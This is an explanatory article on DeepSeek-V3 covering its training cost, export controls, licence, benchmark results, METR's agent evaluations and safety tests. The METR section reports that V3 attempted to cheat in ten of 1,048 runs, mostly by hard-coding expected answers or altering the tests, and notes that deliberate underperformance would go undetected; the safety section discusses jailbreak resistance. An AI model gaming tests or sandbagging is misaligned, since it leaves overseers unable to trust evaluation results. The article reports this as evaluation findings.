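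Zhao and colleagues report a somewhat higher speed of 385 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 38.9 percent of the maximum. The difference arises because the rule of six leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in attention. Their figure of 250 billion operations per token includes this work and gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴, or 386 trillion per second per GPU. (They also give 432 trillion, or 43.7 percent, using a convention that counts attention to later tokens, which the model doesn't use.) They report a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore consistent with each other, though DeepSeek is the only source for them.

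Nvidia tested V3's training on 1,024 H100s, which have the same computing speed as H800s for this purpose, and processed 1,412 tokens per second on each GPU. DeepSeek's rate works out at about 1,540. At Nvidia's speed, pre-training would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9 percent more than DeepSeek reports. A result this close makes the reported GPU-hours credible, although Nvidia made its test easier by forcing tokens to spread evenly over the experts and had DeepSeek's published methods to work from. The test can't show how many GPUs DeepSeek used, or whether there were failed attempts before the final run.

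On Nvidia's newer GB300, the same software processes 4,730 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, V3's pre-training would take about 870,000 GPU-hours, far fewer than on the H800.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. V3 used about a third of that. Meta's dense LLaMA 3.1 405B, which takes 2,448 billion operations per token to train, would cross the threshold after about 4 trillion tokens. A rule based on computation alone can therefore miss a strong model that was trained efficiently, although the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

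### Did V3 show that frontier AI is cheap?

TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* says the cost figure "sent the stock market into a tailspin" in January 2025. Many people concluded that building a frontier model now cost only a few million dollars. That would follow only if the final run accounted for most of DeepSeek's spending and comparable American models cost vastly more.

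The final run was almost certainly a small part of DeepSeek's spending. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek has access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and TechSpot reports SemiAnalysis' total as about 50,000 GPUs of that generation. These estimates are not very stable, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* gives $1.3 billion for the servers.

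The estimates also shouldn't replace $5.6 million as the price of V3, because DeepSeek shares the GPUs with High-Flyer, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. In principle, 10,000 H800s could do all of V3's training in 12 days. If DeepSeek had that many, most of its computing power went to other things, including the research that made the run efficient.

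The cost gap between V3 and American models was also smaller than many people assumed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls V3 "not a unique breakthrough" in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published at the end of January 2025. He argues that its low cost was to be expected, because developers constantly find more efficient ways to train models. He puts the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared V3 with, at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost about five times as much as V3, though the two figures may not count the same things.

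One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* wondered how such sums could justify the enormous revenue investors expected from Nvidia. Part of the answer is that AI companies need chips for much more than the final training run, as the estimates for DeepSeek suggest.

Amodei competes with DeepSeek, so his account isn't neutral, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's costs or DeepSeek's. But the argument doesn't depend much on his exact figure. V3 was cheap to train for its quality, and the methods that made this possible are public. That lowers the cost of training a model as good as V3 but doesn't limit what companies will spend to build a better one.

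### Did V3 show that export controls had failed?

Some people also concluded that the American export controls weren't working, since a Chinese company had been able to train such a model on restricted hardware. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. It adds that overly broad controls cost American chip companies sales and do little for American leadership in AI.

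Amodei disagrees and believes US export controls are slowing Chinese companies down, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. The article quotes him as saying that V3 came close to American models "7-10 months older". He had argued for stricter controls weeks earlier.

V3 is a poor test of the US export rules in force when it came out, since DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally under the earlier 2022 rules. At most, V3 shows that the 2022 rules were badly designed, which the US government had effectively conceded by changing them. SemiAnalysis' estimate of 10,000 H100s would be better evidence that the controls failed, since exporting that chip to China required a licence from the start. But SemiAnalysis also says that the GPUs are in several locations, and if some are outside China, DeepSeek may have had legal access to them.

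Brookings is right that DeepSeek designed V3 around its hardware. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across GPUs, because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. It's less clear that export controls led to DualPipe. The main bottleneck was the InfiniBand connection between machines, which is just as much of a problem with unrestricted chips. Nvidia found that with standard software, communication between H100 machines would take nearly half of each training step. Any company training a model like V3 on eight-GPU machines therefore had a reason to invent something like DualPipe.

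Having more chips is still an advantage when training is efficient. American companies can use DeepSeek's methods too, and Nvidia has built several of them into its own training software. A company with ten times as many GPUs can then train a larger model or run more experiments. Newer hardware can also make it unnecessary to overlap communication with computation, as DeepSeek did. Nvidia's GB200 systems connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, so all 64 GPUs that share a layer's experts fit within one fast network, and Nvidia trains V3 on them without the overlap.

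The controls do seem to have held DeepSeek back, since its engineers say that regulation kept their network to about an eighth of its possible size. No one can tell from a single run how much stronger V3 would have been with more GPUs, or know how hard DeepSeek would have worked on efficiency if it could have bought all the chips it wanted.

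## The open release, and tests against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

V3's low training cost attracted attention because the model seemed to match the best American chat models of 2024. DeepSeek tested it mainly against OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and outsiders later ran their own tests.

### What DeepSeek released

The base model's parameters appeared online on 25 December 2024, a day before the announcement and without any description. In his blog post *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, Simon Willison reported that there were 685 billion parameters, taking up 687.9 gigabytes. According to DeepSeek, 671 billion of these belong to the main model and the rest to the multi-token prediction module.

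DeepSeek also released the chat model, the technical report and code for running the models. It supplied the parameters only in FP8, because it had trained in that format, and included a script to convert them to BF16. It did not release the training data or most of the training code, although it later published some pieces, such as DualPipe. Outsiders can therefore run V3, test it and train it further, but they can't repeat the original training or inspect the training data.

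DeepSeek released the code under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, but the model had its own licence, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* The DeepSeek License Agreement (2023) lets anyone copy, modify, host and redistribute V3 free of charge. Users may not use it for military purposes, harmful disinformation or fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The restrictions also cover models trained on V3's outputs to perform like it. Chinese law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the courts in Hangzhou.

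DeepSeek advertised V3 as "fully open-source", but "open weights" is more accurate because the licence prohibits some uses, which the usual definition of open source doesn't allow. Those restrictions are hard to enforce. DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it's not clear how it could do this to a copy on someone else's computer.

DeepSeek dropped these restrictions three months later. In its release notice (2025) for an updated model, V3-0324, DeepSeek put the model under the MIT License and promised better reasoning, web development and tool use. The update kept the base model and changed only the later training. Willison reports in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324* that within hours a developer had a 4-bit version running at more than 20 tokens per second on a $9,499 Mac.

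V3 was free to use in DeepSeek's web chat and app, but developers paid by the token to use it through DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek charged V2's prices until 8 February 2025. After that, a million tokens of input cost $0.27, or $0.07 if they were cached from an earlier request, and a million tokens of output cost $1.10. At the time, OpenAI charged $2.50 for input and $10 for output with GPT-4o, and Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without caching, the two American models were roughly 9 to 14 times as expensive as V3.

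### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek compared the chat model with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Content | V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems to fix | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
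| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |

V3 scored between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in science and software, far above both in mathematics, and below both in factual knowledge. DeepSeek says V3 did worse on factual knowledge because more of its training went to Chinese knowledge, and V3 did beat both models on a Chinese version of SimpleQA. DeepSeek concludes that V3 performs comparably to leading closed models. That is fair for these two models on these tests, though Claude was clearly better at fixing software, which is closer to real work than the other three tasks.

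The choice of comparison models helped V3 somewhat. By December 2024, OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-4o newer than the one DeepSeek tested. DeepSeek also left out OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers.

DeepSeek also limited every model to about 8,000 tokens of output per question. This probably didn't create V3's lead in mathematics, because a limit most hurts the model that writes the longest answers, and V3 had learned to write long ones.

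The tests of open-ended conversation are less informative, because an older OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, graded the answers. V3 and Claude nearly tied on Arena-Hard, with 85.5 and 85.2, but V3 scored far higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, with 70.0 against 52.0. Both tests are supposed to measure the quality of a chat model's answers, so at least one of them must depend heavily on something else, such as writing styles that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly.

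In an early outside test, Paul Gauthier, who runs a leaderboard for programming tasks in several languages, measured 48.4 percent for V3, close to DeepSeek's own figure of 49.6 percent. Willison reports that this score put V3 second, behind o1 and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why V3 was good at mathematics

On average, V3 solved about 12 of the AIME's 30 problems, Claude about five and GPT-4o about three. DeepSeek attributes much of V3's strength in mathematics to distillation from an R1 model.

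Copying R1's answers directly would have caused problems. They were accurate, but often too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore used an intermediate model for each subject, such as mathematics or programming:

1. It collected two answers to each problem, an ordinary one and one from R1. The R1 answer came with an instruction to reflect and check the work.
2. It trained the intermediate model on both kinds of answer.
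3. It continued with reinforcement learning, until the model used R1's habits of checking even without the instruction.
4. It had this model write many answers and kept the good ones as training examples for V3.

DeepSeek tested the effect of distillation on V2.5, V3's predecessor. The score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 31.1 to 37.4, and answers grew by only 9 percent.

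V3 scored 90.2 on MATH-500. If distillation helped V3 as much as it helped V2.5, it would account for a little over half of V3's improvement on its predecessor, and the larger base model and better data would account for the rest. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek tested distillation on V2.5, a weaker model with more room to improve.

V3's lead in mathematics therefore reflects how DeepSeek trained it to answer more than its mixture-of-experts design or its 8-bit training. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave shorter answers, and a comparison with o1 would have shown how V3 performed against a model that also reasoned at length. The March 2025 update supports this, since it improved V3 without a new base model. Microsoft's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V3-0324*, which reproduces DeepSeek's figures, lists increases from 39.6 to 59.4 on AIME and from 59.1 to 68.4 on GPQA. The new GPQA score is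 higher than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had beaten V3 in December.

### Did V3 learn from OpenAI's models?

DeepSeek says that V3 learned from its own R1, but some people suspected that V3 had also learned from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs of OpenAI's models. The allegation was about R1, but it also matters for V3 because an R1 model supplied V3's reasoning examples.

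DeepSeek answered when it published its research on R1 in *Nature*, in Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to Scientific American, the company's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's researchers were less categorical about V3's base model, from which they had developed the published R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, says they pre-trained the model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. The researchers say they did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pre-training, when the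 learning rate falls.

Accidental copying of this kind is plausible because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text from ChatGPT, and any company that collected web pages would have picked some up. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* raises the possibility that this text made V3's base model better at guessing answers, which would have given R1's reinforcement learning more correct attempts to reward.

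Outsiders can't tell how much of this text there was, or whether DeepSeek left it in on purpose, without seeing the data. DeepSeek's public descriptions don't help much. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives the company zero on all ten of its questions about where data came from and how people were paid for it, apart from synthetic data. It also quotes a general DeepSeek policy that mentions datasets licensed from other companies, while the description of V3's data mentions only web pages and e-books. Both can be true, since some of the e-books may have been licensed. So far the public evidence neither proves the allegation nor rules it out.

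### METR's tests of V3 as an agent

Training data can also inflate scores if it contains the test questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked this for GPQA in February 2025. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* compared V3's performance on the original questions, on versions paraphrased by o1, and on 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, and around 10 percent better on the unpublished questions. A model that had memorised the answers should have done worse on both.

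The result is good evidence that V3's GPQA score was real, though it rests on only eighteen questions, and a difference of 10 percent is about two of them. METR also thinks the result makes contamination of DeepSeek's other tests less likely. That doesn't necessarily follow for AIME 2024, whose problems and solutions were on the web for most of the year before V3's release.

METR was mainly interested in how V3 performed as an agent, working through a task by writing commands, looking at the results and deciding what to do next. It used 83 tasks in areas such as cyberattacks, software engineering, AI research and a model copying itself to other machines. The tasks had taken human experts between five minutes and eight hours each. V3 had a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that took an expert about half an hour. That put it level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well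 above GPT-4o, but below o1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek had used in its comparison.

V3 did worse at AI research. Given eight hours for each of six difficult problems, it matched a human expert at the 24th percentile. This was close to Claude 3 Opus, a model from March 2024, and far below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR ranks V3 very slightly above GPT-4o in its summary but below it in its detailed results, so the two models were presumably about equal. Given 16 hours, V3 did roughly as well as o1 did in one hour.

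The reasons for failure were often basic. V3 kept repeating the same action, invented output for functions that had produced none, and made mistakes when comparing two decimal numbers. The decimal mistakes are surprising, since V3 solved 12 of 30 AIME problems, but an agent has to keep track of a long record of its own actions, while a competition problem includes all the information needed. METR suspects that DeepSeek had hardly trained V3 for agent work, and thinks further training could have helped a lot.

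METR repeated the exercise in June 2025 with a different set of tasks. It again calculated a time horizon, the length of the tasks (in human working time) that a model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Time horizon, minutes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 | 4.4–18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 | 9.3–35.0 |
| V3 (December 2024) | 18.5 | 8.8–34.7 |
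| V3-0324 (March 2025) | 23.1 | 11.0–41.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 | 13.0–58.4 |

The models rank in the same order as in February, but the intervals are so wide that small differences, such as the one between V3 and its update, may be due to chance. METR spent only about a day adapting its software to each model, so V3's real ability could be somewhat higher. Both evaluations suggest that, as an agent, V3 was about six months behind the best American models, a larger gap than DeepSeek's question-and-answer tests imply.

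METR also looked for cheating and found ten attempts by V3 in 1,048 runs. In most cases of cheating across the models tested, the agent wrote the expected answers into its program or changed the tests that checked it. None of the attempts earned full marks.

### Safety

The technical report contains no tests of how V3 responds to dangerous requests or of whether it could help someone cause serious harm. It touches on safety in two places. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had V3 judge answers to open-ended questions and used the majority of several judgements as feedback. The report also gives V3's scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers and includes a safety category. A model can recognise safe answers well enough to score highly in that category and still give unsafe ones.

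DeepSeek later published safety scores for V3 in *DeepSeek-R1*. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, V3 scored 96.0 with the risk-control system that DeepSeek runs alongside its own service, and 67.0 without it. The average over several safety tests was 96.3 with the system and 91.5 without. The lower figures apply to people who download V3, because they get only the model. They can also weaken its remaining safeguards through further training, a risk that Guo and colleagues acknowledge for public models.

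Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), researchers at the telecommunications company China Unicom, tested V3 in Chinese for *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. V3 refused 59.8 percent of risky questions, the lowest rate among 14 models; the highest was 77.7 percent. It did worst on questions about discrimination, refusing only 23.9 percent. Yet the researchers classed just two of its 462 answers (0.43 percent) as harmful.

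The same study included a multiple-choice test of whether models recognise risky content. V3 got 84.2 percent right, compared with 91.1 percent for the best model, from Alibaba's Qwen series. The score partly measures political conformity, because the test follows a Chinese government standard. In one question, the model has to decide whether posting evidence online that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines is incitement to split the country. V3 answered no, and Zhang and colleagues marked it wrong. Other failures were more serious by any standard, such as advice to bribe officials.

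Microsoft says its staff and outside researchers found V3 "less aligned than other models", with lower scores on safety tests and less resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Microsoft gives no figures and recommends its own content filter as a remedy, but the finding is consistent with DeepSeek's HarmBench score without risk control.

The most alarming safety results from early 2025 concern R1, and they are a poor guide to V3 because the two models performed differently when compared. In one widely reported test, researchers at a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 harmful prompts to R1, which blocked none of them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's reasoning, reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. In China Unicom's tests, R1 was worse than V3 at recognising risky content but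 refused risky questions more often.

None of these safety tests measured how much V3 could help someone plan, for example, a biological attack. METR's tasks come closest to testing dangerous capabilities, and they mainly cover cyberattacks and autonomy. METR found no strong evidence that V3 could do such work beyond what an expert can do in half an hour. It also warned that its methods would not detect a model that deliberately underperformed.

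### V3's successors

In August 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1, which is the same size as V3 but had more training on long texts. Its 32K stage used 630 billion tokens, ten times as many as V3's. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025.

A preview of V4 came out on 24 April 2026, again with open weights. DeepSeek (2026) gives its context length as one million tokens, about eight times V3's. The official version of the larger model, V4 Pro, followed on 13 August. DeepSeek said it "greatly enhances agent capabilities", according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). METR had found V3 weakest in this area. In September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, and its update of 17 October is the most recent model on DeepSeek's list of releases.
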